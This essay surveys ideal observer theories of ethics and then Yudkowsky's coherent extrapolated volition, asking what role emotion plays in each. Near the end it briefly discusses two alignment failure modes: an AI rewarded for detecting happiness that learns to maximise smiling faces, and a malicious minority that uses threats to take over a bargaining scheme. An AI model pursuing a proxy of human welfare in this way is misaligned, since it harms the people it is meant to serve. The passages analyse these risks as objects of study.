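Ben-Moshe calls the result a modest ideal observer theory, so he and Sayre-McCord disagree partly about how much idealization makes an observer ideal. They agree that Hume's spectator knows far less than Firth's. This helps a theory that makes verdicts depend on feeling, because we have a much better idea of how an ordinary person feels when she sympathizes with a man's family and colleagues than of how an omniscient being feels. But her feelings may pick up the prejudices of the people she sympathizes with.

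### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith began *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with pity, which we feel for other people's misery when we see it or vividly imagine it. His spectator reaches a judgment in steps, which Clare's case can illustrate. Her friend and lodger, Owen, stole £600 from her and then spent the evening helping her look for it.

The spectator first imagines being in Clare's situation, going through the drawers and later learning that Owen had the money all along. He then feels his own anger on her behalf and compares it with what she feels. If she wants her money back and wants Owen out of the house, the spectator can go along with this, and finding that the two feelings match is the same as approving of hers. If she wanted to set fire to Owen's parents' house, her anger would go well beyond his and he would disapprove of it. Smith held that resentment can also be too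 weak, and that we call this defect insensibility or "want of spirit". If Clare shrugged and offered Owen a loan, the spectator would be angrier than she was and would think that something was wrong.

The spectator uses his judgment of Clare's reaction to judge Owen. Owen deserves punishment if any reasonable person would share Clare's resentment. People can also judge themselves this way. Owen could ask how his evening would look to somebody who knew the facts and had no stake in them. Smith thought that habit makes this so easy that we hardly notice doing it.

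Hume's spectator shares pleasures and pains, whereas Smith's shares gratitude and resentment, which depend on motives as well as results. If Owen had thrown the money away by accident with some old newspapers, Clare would be just as poor, but Smith's spectator would not share a demand for punishment. Kauppinen therefore thinks Smith gives the better account of blame.

The spectator's anger is milder than Clare's because, however hard he tries to imagine her situation, he knows that the money and the friend are not his. Clare wants other people to feel with her, and she can get this only by lowering her anger to a level they can reach. Smith compared this to music, in which she has to "flatten" the sharpness of her natural tone to be in harmony with the people around her. Their feelings never match exactly, but they come close enough for them to get along.

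The spectator still feels anger at this lower pitch. Smith's theory requires a spectator who feels, because one who only registered that Clare had a grievance would have no feeling to compare with hers and so could neither approve nor disapprove of her anger.

It is less clear that the spectator's pitch is the right one. He feels less than Clare partly because he has no stake in the matter, which is what we want from a judge, and partly because people are bad at imagining what they have not been through, which is a defect. Suppose a couple lose a child and nobody they know has ever lost one. If the proper level of grief is the level their friends can share, their grief counts as excessive because their friends cannot fully imagine it. Firth's observer can imagine every experience perfectly, but might then feel everything as strongly as the sufferer does. Smith himself thought that moral feelings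 are most easily corrupted when a partial spectator is close by and the impartial ones are far away.

### Brandt's calm observer

Brandt made calm an explicit condition. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he described the person whose reactions matter as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal. This resembles Firth's list, with vivid imagination in place of omnipercipience and calm in place of dispassion. (Brandt later developed a more demanding test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy.)

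Calm in this sense rules out anger, grief, fatigue and other states that distort a person's reactions. An angry person is quick to see bad intentions, and grief can make other people's troubles seem trivial. Fatigue isn't an emotion, but it can make a small unkindness look like a betrayal or leave someone not caring about anything. Brandt's condition therefore concerns the judge's state, whereas Firth's definition of dispassion concerns whether an emotion rests on a belief about some particular individual.

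Firth's test and Brandt's test of calm exclude different people. A manager whose kitchen flooded that morning may be harsh with an employee for being late. He has nothing against this employee and would have snapped at anyone, so Firth's definition does not obviously exclude his reaction, but Brandt's does. A woman who has quietly disliked her brother-in-law for twenty years is calm about it, so Brandt needs the separate requirement of impartiality to exclude her.

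If the observer must be calm rather than emotionless, the three claims that seemed to conflict can all be true: the verdict is a reaction, the reaction involves feeling, and the observer is calm. Calm limits the state in which she reacts but doesn't stop her from reacting. Someone who is rested, sober and in no hurry can still feel sorry for Clare and think badly of Owen.

### Wrongs that call for outrage

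Suppose a man reads in the newspaper that guards starved their prisoners and made them fight each other for bread because the guards found it funny. He says it was wrong, in the tone he would use about an overdue library book. Most of us would suspect that he has not taken it in. If outrage is the fitting response to such cruelty, and a calm observer's reaction determines how wrong an act is, the observer may rate the cruelty too low.

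Hume and Smith both give this worry some support. Hume wrote that anger is part of our nature and that lacking it can be a sign of weakness. He added that when anger rises to cruelty, our pity for the victims turns against the cruel person and produces a stronger hatred than we feel on any other occasion.

The standard reply is that calm affects how a judge reaches a verdict but not how severe the verdict is. A judge can calmly sentence a man to life in prison. But she has a sentencing scale to apply, whereas an ideal observer has only its own reactions to go by. If those are always mild, it seems that no wrong can be very grave.

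Hume distinguishes calm feelings from weak ones. We can measure how strong a feeling is by what the person would do or give up because of it, and by which other feelings it overrides. Someone who reads about the guards and quietly decides to spend the next ten years bringing them to court has a calm but very strong feeling. If another reader throws the newspaper across the room and then does nothing more about it, that feeling is violent but may be weak. A calm observer can therefore be strongly appalled by the guards' conduct and judge it as severely as anyone would.

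Brandt also wanted his observer to be vividly imaginative, and the more fully it meets this condition, the harder it is for it to stay calm. Hume's example of the surgeon's irons suggests that people do not stay calm when they vividly imagine pain. An observer who pictures the fight for the bread in full detail, from each prisoner's point of view, will probably be horrified.

The best reply is to take "calm" to describe the observer's state when it begins to consider the case. The observer isn't tired, bereaved or already furious about something else, and whatever the facts then make it feel is part of the verdict. It can therefore be angry at the guards, which meets the objection.

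### Prinz against empathy, and Kauppinen's reply

Hume and Smith both built moral judgment on our capacity to share other people's feelings, which we now usually call empathy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees that moral judgments rest on emotion but thinks empathy is the wrong capacity to rely on. He objects, in passages that Kauppinen quotes and answers, that empathy favours people who are close to us, similar to us or cute, that it is easily manipulated, and that nobody can empathize with thousands of victims at once. He adds that we condemn crimes against ourselves, where there is nobody else to empathize with. Prinz calls Hume's common point of view "bad psychology" because people rarely take it up. In his own account, punishment and our parents' anger teach us as children to react emotionally to kinds of action such as theft.

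Kauppinen accepts much of this as a criticism of empathy in its natural state. He argues, for example, against Michael Slote, who explains moral obligation through untutored empathy and holds that killing an innocent person face to face violates a stronger obligation than killing one from the air. Kauppinen imagines a soldier who shoots an Afghan family to relieve his frustration, and a drone operator in Miami who kills such a family for the same reason. We may recoil more from the soldier, but if we put ourselves in the family's position, we will object to the missile as much as to the bullets.

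He defends empathy that people regulate by reference to an ideal perspective. In his example, a rich man brushes past a beggar, who mutters "Jerk". If I empathize with the beggar, I resent the rich man, but if I then listen to the rich man at the casino, I may come to resent the beggar. I could escape the discomfort by ordering another cocktail and forgetting about the beggar, but the conflict between the two would remain. To regulate my empathy properly, I have to look at the encounter from each side, then reconsider it without relying on loyalties and ideals that others may not share. This strengthens empathy for people who are distant or different and weakens it for people who are close.

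This gives Kauppinen answers to Prinz's cases. We don't need to empathize with thousands of victims, because we form principles from small cases and apply them to large ones. When I am the victim, I can ask whether I would condemn the same act if someone else had suffered it. And since the empathy he has in mind is mainly shared resentment, as in Smith, it can lead us to approve of punishment that makes the offender suffer.

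He cites experiments by Eran Halperin and colleagues as evidence that people can regulate emotion in roughly this way. They showed Israeli participants a presentation designed to make them angry at Palestinians, and asked some to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached manner. These participants reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies than the others. The researchers found a similar effect in a follow-up about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, and it was still present five months later.

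As Kauppinen acknowledges, cold detachment is not the attitude of a sympathetic spectator, and the researchers did not ask for moral judgments. The result also doesn't show whether the calmer participants judged better, since people can talk themselves out of justified anger. A more direct test would need to check the other half of the process, whether people who consider a stranger's point of view become angrier on the stranger's behalf.

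Part of the dispute is verbal, because Prinz uses "empathy" for a kind of emotional mimicry and Kauppinen uses it for something people can correct. But they also disagree about where moral norms come from. Kauppinen argues that someone must have condemned theft or cruelty before parents could pass the norm on. He thinks impartial empathy with victims best explains how that happened, though he says the question needs more evidence. On Prinz's view, a judge could be angry at cruelty as such without sharing any victim's feelings.

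## An observer with compassion or virtue

Hume, Smith and Brandt gave their judges feelings, but none stipulated that the judge must be kind. Campbell points out that Smith didn't need to. Smith's spectator imagines receiving a kindness, shares the recipient's pleasure, and so comes to approve of kindness. Other philosophers doubt that imagination and impartiality will always have this result, so they stipulate that the observer cares about other people.

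In a 1956 reply to Firth, Richard Henson wrote that he could see "no reason to suppose" that Firth's observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. The observer knows and vividly imagines how much a burn hurts, but someone can do both and still not mind that other people have burns. Impartiality doesn't guarantee concern either, since someone who cares about nobody is also impartial.

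### Campbell's argument for benevolence

Campbell notes that we want many things only for the sake of something else. For example, a racing driver who wants to go fast only in order to win would stop caring about speed if he stopped caring about winning. Campbell calls caring about something for its own sake a final care, and argues that all our other cares depend on final ones. An observer with no final cares would be indifferent to everything, so either the theorist must specify a final care or the observer must already have some of its own.

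Firth's ideal observer has compassion because it is otherwise a normal human being. Campbell thinks it is unsafe to rely on this, since some people enjoy the misery of others and psychopaths are indifferent to it. Firth could say that such people aren't normal, but they would become normal if an accident killed everyone else. He could instead define "normal" by how most people are now, even if the population later changes. Morality would still depend on the dispositions people happen to have. The philosopher David Lewis accepted a theory of this kind, but it disturbed him that if we had been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", we would have been right to call them values.

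Campbell does not think that Lewis's discomfort refutes the theory. But he asks why anyone would want to copy the reactions of ordinary people rather than those of psychopaths. Presumably ordinary people have something that psychopaths lack and that matters to morality. If so, we should identify it and give it to the observer directly. He proposes benevolence, which he defines as an impartial final care for the welfare of conscious creatures.

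His observer knows the relevant facts, reasons well, is benevolent, and has the simplest psychology that allows for these traits. A more complicated observer might have a harmless quirk, such as wanting everybody to raise their left arm at 4.23 on a Tuesday, which would make doing so morally valuable.

Campbell even drops omnipercipience. He likes beetroot chips, and a friend who finds beetroot repulsive sometimes buys them for him. The friend may never have imagined enjoying them, but he knows that Campbell does, and he cares about Campbell. The ideal observer needs to know how an experience affects someone's welfare but need not relive it. This helps with Jaśtal's worry that an observer who shared everyone's feelings would have no independent reaction left. Campbell still thinks people must at some time have imagined experiences other than their own to come to care about welfare.

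Campbell leaves open whether benevolence is a feeling or only a desire that creatures fare well. Stephen Darwall, whom Campbell quotes, argues that caring involves more than such a desire, because if someone I care about is suffering, I am sad for him, whereas an unsatisfied desire would only leave me disappointed or frustrated. Campbell leans toward including feeling because we would want to know how a better version of ourselves would feel about our lives, as well as what it would want for us. But his theory can work with either view. If benevolence is a desire, and desires don't require feeling, even an observer with no emotions could be benevolent.

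### Rankin's passionate judge

Rankin starts from Jonathan Harrison's suggestion that the theory should concern ideal moral reactions instead of ideal observers. She takes Harrison to require that the being who has the reaction be dispassionate, and argues that it should be passionate. Harrison's position is a little puzzling, because Campbell reports that in 1956 Harrison objected to Firth's dispassionate observer and found Smith's spectator, whose sympathy stirs passion, more plausible. He may have changed his mind, or used "dispassionate" in more than one sense.

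One of Rankin's reasons for giving the ideal observer passion is that passion motivates action. If a child falls through the ice on a pond, a being without passion might work out that rescuing her would be best and still not be moved to do it. This is plausible if, as Hume thought, reason alone cannot move us. But we are the ones who have to act, and the observer's passion doesn't automatically become ours. A man might accept that a passionate judge would want him to repay a loan and still not feel like repaying it. Campbell allows for such people, whom he considers bizarre but not necessarily irrational. Rankin's point is more convincing if it means that we are more easily moved by the reactions of a judge who resembles us.

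Her other reason is that a passionate judge keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. Kawall compared predicting an ideal observer's reactions with predicting a bat's behavior, but people have watched many bats and no ideal observers. We have to predict an ideal observer's reactions largely from our own, which will work better if it has feelings like ours.

Neither reason shows which passions the judge should have. Jealousy, for example, motivates people, and we understand it very well. So Rankin's argument supports an observer with feelings, but we need a further argument to show that those feelings should be kind.

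### Kawall's virtuous observer

Virtue ethicists often hold that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, Kawall (2002) objects that virtuous people can do terrible things when they are ignorant or impaired. Oedipus, a decent man, sleeps with his mother because he doesn't know who she is. A saint on a hallucinogen throws a child from a tall building to teach her to fly. Kawall therefore appeals to an observer outside the situation, and holds that an act is right if and only if a fully informed, unimpaired and virtuous observer would deem it right. By "unimpaired" he means that the observer has enough time to think and is free from drugs, threats and personal interests in the people involved.

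This observer has emotions because it has virtues. Kawall quotes Lawrence Blum's description of compassion as a complex emotional attitude that involves dwelling imaginatively on another person's condition, actively caring about his good and responding to him with some intensity. Kawall thinks an observer without such attitudes might be fully informed and impartial but still mildly sadistic. Firth's normality condition doesn't rule out such an observer, and it might even exclude a saint, because a saint's kindness is far from normal.

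Harrison argued that if an ideal observer approved of something we had always thought wrong, we would want to be shown that the approval was right rather than simply give in. Kawall replies that we would have reason to defer to an observer who was more compassionate and less biased than we are, as long as we value those traits.

Kawall later explained that by "deem it right" he means a form of approval, so the phrase need not bring back the regress that arises when the observer's reaction is a belief about rightness. The observer does not ask what ideal observers would think, just as a person with good eyesight does not consult a theory of vision to see. An honest observer cares about the truth, and a grateful one cares about the people who have helped it.

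Kawall also thinks we can learn how a virtuous observer would react by studying good people. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and set up a house in New York in 1933 for people made homeless by the Depression. She treated poverty and injustice as important and, as far as we know, never took the motion of comets into account. Kawall doubts that more information or a better character would have reversed these priorities. This is a good answer to Rankin's worry about what humans can grasp, although it assumes we can already tell who the good people are.

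### The charge of circularity

Harrison later turned against the whole approach. In a passage from 1971 that Campbell quotes, he says that we give the observer certain traits because we approve of them, and that this amounts to "rigging the election". If the observer didn't approve of what we approve of, we would change the definition until it did. David Enoch similarly argues that anyone who idealizes the observer needs some reason for doing so besides getting the right answers.

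Harrison was criticizing Firth's list of traits, which includes consistency and dispassion, so adding benevolence did not create the problem. But Firth could answer him more easily than someone who adds benevolence can, because Firth's traits come from everyday complaints about bias. A jealous man will usually admit that jealousy can distort his judgment, but someone who thinks morality is mainly about honour or obedience may deny that caring about everyone's welfare would improve his.

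Campbell first replies that his definition contains no moral words. We can find out whether someone cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures without deciding whether it is good that she does. "Welfare" is harder to describe neutrally, because it means what is good for someone. But what is good for someone concerns that individual's interests rather than right and wrong, and Campbell thinks his theory fits best with accounts on which welfare depends on mental states such as pleasure.

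Kawall has more trouble, because "virtuous" sounds like a moral word. One option he mentions is to define the virtues as the traits that are essential to a flourishing human life, though he doubts that this account is ultimately tenable. His doctoral dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), takes another route:

1. Psychologically healthy human beings have ideals about what a person should be like.
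2. These ideals pick out a class of semi-ideal observers.
3. The ideals of the semi-ideal observers determine the traits of the ideal observers, whose judgments fix what is right.

If this works, no philosopher has to decide in advance that compassion is a virtue. But much depends on what "healthy" means. People with no mental disorder can admire ruthlessness, and if we count them as unhealthy for that reason, we have already made a moral judgment.

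These replies keep moral words out of the definition, but Harrison can still ask why we chose benevolence rather than, say, curiosity. Campbell's second reply is that he is proposing an improved concept of moral value, not reporting what people mean by moral words, and he notes that Enoch himself exempts such proposals from the objection. He thinks we may use our existing moral beliefs to settle what morality is about, and these rule out an observer who cares only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia. The circularity would be fatal only if something were valuable independently of anyone's responses, because the observer would then merely detect its value. Ben-Moshe also gives up the claim about meaning. His modest theory, which builds on Smith, sets out the conditions under which people's responses have the authority to constitute moral judgments.

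I think the second reply does answer the charge of vicious circularity, but it makes Campbell's theory less appealing. He concedes that his reason for making the observer care about welfare is the same as the reason other philosophers give for thinking that only welfare matters, so the observer does not strengthen the case for that view. He offers instead an account of what it is for welfare to matter. His theory also guarantees, as Firth's does not, that welfare is valuable in every possible world, because nobody could be benevolent without caring about welfare. But this guarantee comes from the definition of the observer. Being told that a benevolent human being favours happiness therefore teaches us nothing about human beings, whereas learning that every informed and impartial one does would.

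Choosing the traits also gives power to whoever does it, which is one reason to share Yudkowsky's reluctance to select the good emotions by hand.

### What a benevolent observer would favour

Campbell's observer cares about nothing for its own sake except welfare, and it counts everyone's welfare equally, so its verdicts are utilitarian. Campbell accepts this, and even accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. He would also drop words like "duty" and speak only of what is better or worse.

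An observer like this does not care what people deserve. Suppose that one of the guards who starved their prisoners for amusement escapes to an uninhabited island. Everyone believes he is dead, and he will never harm anyone again. Campbell's observer would prefer him to be happy there, but Smith's spectator, who shares the prisoners' resentment, might well not.

Promises raise a similar difficulty. A woman promises her dying father that she will burn his letters, then secretly sells them to a collector, who enjoys reading them. If welfare is a matter of mental states, nobody is worse off, and the observer will be glad that she sold them. Campbell could say that people do better if they are disposed to keep promises, just as he says that the world goes better if parents favour their own children. The observer would then approve of the disposition but still be pleased that she broke this promise.

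To argue that only welfare matters in itself, Campbell asks us to imagine a world where everyone is miserable. We could make them happy by flipping a switch, without changing how free they are. Most people would agree there is some moral pressure to flip it. He then supposes that the switch would make people freer but no better off, and finds no moral pressure at all. He suspects that those who disagree have come to value freedom for its own sake because it usually makes people happier. He admits he has no argument that would persuade them, and the same stalemate is likely over promises and desert.

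A benevolent observer need not reach utilitarian verdicts. Campbell's observer does because benevolence is its only motive. Kawall's observer is also honest, so it can object to the sale of the letters. Kawall can also keep more of our ordinary moral vocabulary. *Virtue theory, ideal observers, and the supererogatory* (Kawall 2008) uses the attitudes of virtuous observers to explain acts that are good but go beyond duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. However, each virtue Kawall adds brings another of our moral opinions into the description of the observer, which makes Harrison's charge harder to answer.

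### How much of the dispute is verbal

Firth's definition of dispassion excludes only emotions that depend on who somebody is. Campbell puts the same restriction on benevolence. His observer may want to help Ann before Ben because Ann is in more pain, but not because she is Ann. A benevolent observer can therefore be dispassionate in Firth's weak sense, and Firth said it would not be a logical mistake to give his observer love and compassion. People who want a compassionate observer may have the same observer in mind as people who want a dispassionate one. The two are easy to confuse, and Campbell notes that R. M. Hare described the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone but cited only Firth, who had rejected the idea.

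A compassionate or virtuous observer would conflict with a dispassionate one if its passions included love for particular people, or if "dispassionate" meant having no emotions at all. Otherwise, the main disagreement is about whether the theory needs to stipulate that the observer is benevolent. Firth thought that enough knowledge and disinterestedness made this unnecessary, whereas Campbell and Kawall think that an observer with both might still be cold or cruel.

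Firth's definitions do not exclude an ideal observer who hates left-handed people, though he predicts on psychological grounds that no ideal observer would. If he is right, adding benevolence to the definition makes no difference to this case. If he is wrong, Campbell and Kawall can still condemn the persecution of left-handed people and Firth cannot, but they need to explain why a kind observer's reactions should count for more than those of an equally well-informed cruel one.

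## Extrapolated volition: people's own emotions as the starting material

Campbell and Kawall each had to decide what their observer cares about and defend that choice to people who would have chosen differently. Yudkowsky tried to avoid the choice, so coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the emotions people already have. He considered extrapolating compassion and leaving out hatred, but rejected the idea. CEV includes both, and what becomes of each depends on how the person who feels it would change.

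Yudkowsky writes that the process passes through the whole human psychology of decision-making, including moral argument, "human emotion" and the ideas people pick up from one another, because all of these change what people choose. The AI would model each mind in enough detail to try to predict how a person would respond to new knowledge or a year of thinking, and what opinions they would hold after growing up for another fifty years. It would do this without putting anyone through these changes.

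Emotions therefore affect the prediction at more than one point. A woman who is afraid of dogs wants fewer of them in the park today. Her fear also makes her avoid dogs, so she never learns that most of them are friendly. The AI has to predict whether she would still be afraid if she knew dogs better, and what she would then want for the park.

An AI that predicts people's feelings in great detail might create simulated people who have those feelings. Yudkowsky wanted to rule this out, but worried that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the predictions or keep the extrapolation from starting. He hoped that the wishes most people share would be easier to predict than any one person's.

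### Why not give the AI moral principles?

Yudkowsky's main argument against simply giving an AI good principles, such as "prevent suffering" and "be fair", is that moral principles make sense only to someone who already has human emotions. When a teacher tells a class never to hurt anyone, the children understand that she doesn't mean vaccinations, or telling a friend that his story is dull. She doesn't have to list these exceptions because they share her feelings about pain, friendship and honesty. A mind built from scratch wouldn't share those feelings, so it would have only her words to go on.

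Yudkowsky puts the point in the form of a sum:

*U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …*

Here *x* is a possible state of the world, and each term is what one human drive contributes to how good that state is for us. There are hundreds of drives, and he takes 245 as an illustration. Even if ten principles gave the AI copies of the first ten drives, the copies would be inexact, and the other 235 drives would be missing.

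Leaving drives out does more damage than copying them inexactly. Suppose the AI's list includes safety but not liberty. Locking everyone indoors would make people slightly safer, and the AI would count the loss of liberty as no reason against it. Yudkowsky refers to the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress and care about nothing else that people love. He adds that most people who propose such lists would not even copy ten emotions. They would copy ten moral statements that sound right to them and leave out the emotions that human listeners use to interpret those statements.

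Yudkowsky admits that human psychology isn't based on utility functions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) identifies a further difficulty for a formula like this one. Realistic decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables, and nobody can assess their effects one at a time. A joke that adds to the pleasure of a wedding may ruin a funeral, so we can't give it a fixed value and add that to the total. This makes a short list of principles look even less adequate.

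Firth avoided the problem by stipulating that his observer is otherwise a normal human being, which gives the observer all the drives. Yudkowsky can't stipulate this of an AI, so he has it study normal people.

The argument shows that a short list would leave out much of what we care about, but not that every drive is worth keeping. The hundreds of drives presumably include envy and the urge to humiliate people. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes "human", meaning how we are, from "humane", meaning how we, being human, wish we were. Extrapolation is supposed to take us from the first to the second.

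### Recoil

Many people's first reaction to CEV is that human beings are too selfish or stupid for an AI to give them what they want. Yudkowsky replies that people who say this have usually imagined something that others might want, such as a future of endless trashy entertainment, and said "Yuck" to it. He says the extrapolation works through the part of them that recoiled, not the part that imagined the bad future. If most people would recoil from such a future once they saw it clearly, it is not their volition.

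He gives the same reply to anyone who says that human beings are rotten, which is that the speaker must be comparing them with something better. The idea of something better came from a human mind, so an AI that studies human minds can find it there.

This is a good reply to the fear that CEV would give people what they say they want today, but it does not show that everyone recoils from the same things. A man may recoil from a future in which he is a slave but be comfortable with one in which he owns slaves. Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish majority might permit people to create and torture conscious beings, since the majority would lose nothing by it.

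People can also be wrong to recoil. Yudkowsky says most abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might even have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He also expects something about any good future to horrify us. So the AI has to predict whether people would still be disgusted after they had learned more and thought about it, rather than go by their present disgust.

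### Fred's hatred

The example of Fred shows how the procedure treats a single emotion. Fred says he must kill Steve to protect other people, but he really hates Steve. His people believe in celestial beings of pure energy, and he hopes to become one because he would then hate nobody.

Yudkowsky's first condition is that Fred knows more. If Fred learned that Steve hurts nobody, he would lose his stated reason for killing him. But he hated Steve before he had that reason, and would probably find another. Learning about himself would help more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article edited by Yudkowsky and others, describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes that his motives are good. If he saw in a printout of all his emotions how bitter he is toward people who wear green shoes, he would change his mind. A similar printout would show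 Fred that he is acting out of hatred, which he already believes is never an appropriate reason to kill.

If Fred also thought faster, he might notice sooner that his plan contradicts his principles. Arbital gives the example of a person who wants revenge on the Capulets but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. But thinking faster could also help Fred find better excuses. And even if he admitted the contradiction and gave up the plan, he might still hate Steve and want him dead.

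The third condition, that Fred is more the person he wishes he were, applies to his hatred because he wishes that he hated nobody. The AI checks whether this wish depends on the myth about celestial beings, and finds that it would grow stronger over the years if he stopped believing in them. It then predicts that Fred would reject the plan if he hated Steve less.

The fact that someone would regret a decision if the emotion behind it faded proves little on its own about what they really wanted, because almost any decision based on an emotion would look worse to the person then. If a mother loved her baby less, she might regret the nights she spent walking it up and down, but we wouldn't conclude that she never really wanted to comfort it. Yudkowsky's case against Fred's hatred works because Fred already wishes to be rid of it and would still wish this if he knew more.

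Yudkowsky doesn't apply the fourth condition, growing up farther together, to Fred's case. But he also wants our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so before the AI predicts what Fred would want, it checks which of his desires he wants it to take into account. Fred would presumably ask it to ignore his hatred.

Yudkowsky is asking only whether killing Steve would help Fred, not whether murder is wrong. He says that he would not kill Steve for Fred in any case, because he has ethics of his own.

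Firth's test of dispassion also excludes Fred's hatred, but for a different reason. Suppose Greg hates Steve too and is proud of it, because he was brought up to think that only cowards drop a grudge. Firth's observer cannot share Greg's hatred, because it depends on who Steve is. But in CEV, Greg's hatred stays unless greater knowledge and longer thought would make him want to lose it. If they wouldn't, Greg's volition may include Steve's death, and Steve has to rely on his own volition and other people's for protection.

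The procedure can also remove feelings that most of us admire. A young soldier is ashamed of pitying his prisoners and wishes he were harder. If he would still wish this after learning all about the prisoners and himself, the procedure removes his pity for the same reason it removes Fred's hatred.

In Arbital's version, greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control replace the wish to be a better person. Arbital adds that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Fred's case seems easy because most of us side with the part of him that disapproves of hatred.

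### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of the ways predictions about people's wishes can go wrong. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

| Measure | What it describes | His example | An emotional example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow | A man whose brother cheated him may forgive him or never speak to him again, depending on whether they happen to meet |
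| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You would not want the banana if you got it, and would complain if you didn't | A mother would be hurt if her son left home and would despise him if he stayed |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now | A future self values cheesecake enormously, for reasons you can't understand | Fred forgives a man he now wants to kill |

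An extrapolated wish can lie at a short, medium or long distance from your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish if someone explained it to you. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious only after long education and argument. You would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible, not merely annoying or outrageous. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at medium distance. He suspects that we would call the distance short if people routinely altered their own minds, because Fred's regret after losing his hatred would then seem no stranger than his regret at choosing the wrong box.

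He doesn't think we should treat one another in this way, because our guesses about what others would come to want are too unreliable and we are too fond of interfering in people's lives for their own good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept their decision. He makes an exception for very powerful wishes. If Fred had a genie and demanded something disastrous, a genie that warned him and then obeyed would not be helping him.

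If spread and muddle are both too high, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Distance matters most when the AI is considering bringing something about, because a wish we can't understand can justify preventing something much more easily than causing it. For example, if our extrapolated selves, grown far beyond what we can understand, would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky sees little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but good reason to stop people destroying it.

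### Strength of feeling as a weight

CEV also needs a way to compare people's wishes when they conflict. Yudkowsky says that coherence, the agreement among extrapolated wishes, increases as more people agree and decreases as more disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less. It also increases when people support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%.

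He gives no formula, but an invented one shows how this could happen. Suppose that a group's weight is its percentage of the population, multiplied by the strength of its preference and then by the clarity of its preference, with strength and clarity each running from 0 to 1:

- The majority: 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6
- The minority: 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9

The minority wins, but this result depends heavily on the made-up numbers. If the majority's strength were 0.4 instead of 0.2, its weight would be 12 and it would win. At 0.3, the two groups would tie. Any real version of the rule would need a scale for comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and Yudkowsky doesn't supply one.

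The phrase about settled philosophy matters because, as Hume saw, a strong feeling can be calm. If the AI measured only agitation, it would give a father's steady care for his disabled son less weight than a football fan's rage at a referee. Counting settled convictions gives the father's care more weight, but the AI must then compare one person's anguish with another's considered principle, and it is hard to see what common unit it could use.

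Arbital considers measuring enjoyment more directly. Some people prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so their preferences are circular. One could help such a person by using neurotransmitters to find out which pizza he would enjoy most intensely. But the article says it would be unhelpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni merely because he would enjoy the taste most. The intensity of a feeling can settle a choice between toppings the person accepts, but it does not override his principles.

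A rule that gives strong feelings more weight might also tempt people to work themselves up. Yudkowsky would like his personal choices to affect the extrapolation, but not in any way he could understand well enough to manipulate. The rest of the procedure gives some protection, because the AI would predict how strongly people would feel after reflection, when they might be embarrassed at having worked themselves up.

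Yudkowsky demoted these rules in the same essay. He decided that he had confused the starting procedure, meant to find out what solution humanity wants, with a pleasant world in which people might then live. If the starting procedure always balanced one group's wishes against another's, even strong agreement might not be enough to replace a bad procedure with a better one. He therefore moved the rules about coherence and influence to the description of the pleasant world, and said they belonged in the starting procedure only if they did not make it hard to replace. He left the earlier passage in to show that he was still working things out. The passage is evidence that he thought strength of feeling should matter, but he never settled how much.

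Arbital keeps the idea that a few people who care a great deal can prevail over many who care little. It refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which the parties bargain as if in a parliament and can use most of their limited influence on the issue they care about most. If an AI could provide for everybody, few people would gain much by hurting animals, so a small group strongly opposed to this should be able to stop it.

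In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note accepting an objection by Thomas Cederborg that rules out random dictatorship as the starting point for a bargain. A bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version each of them would then have a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an empty future is worth 0 and heaven is worth 1, the others can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 without an agreement. They would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for not being tortured.

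A fair voting share is therefore not enough to prevent people with extreme malice from taking over. Yudkowsky expects people's hatreds to cancel out and their loves to add up, but the 1% in this example win by threatening everyone else, so they don't need others to share their hatred.

### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to build the AI's goal out of human emotion much more directly. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed to make unconditional love for all humans the machines' primary emotion. *Magical Categories*, in which Yudkowsky later criticized the plan, quotes its two stages:

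1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Programmers hard-wire what these machines have learned into more intelligent machines as their innate emotional values, so that our happiness rewards them and our unhappiness does the opposite.

Yudkowsky objects that such an AI would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. During training, happy people and smiling faces nearly always appear together. A machine rewarded for making people happy may learn to pursue smiling faces instead, and we might not notice until it had the power to make smiles without people.

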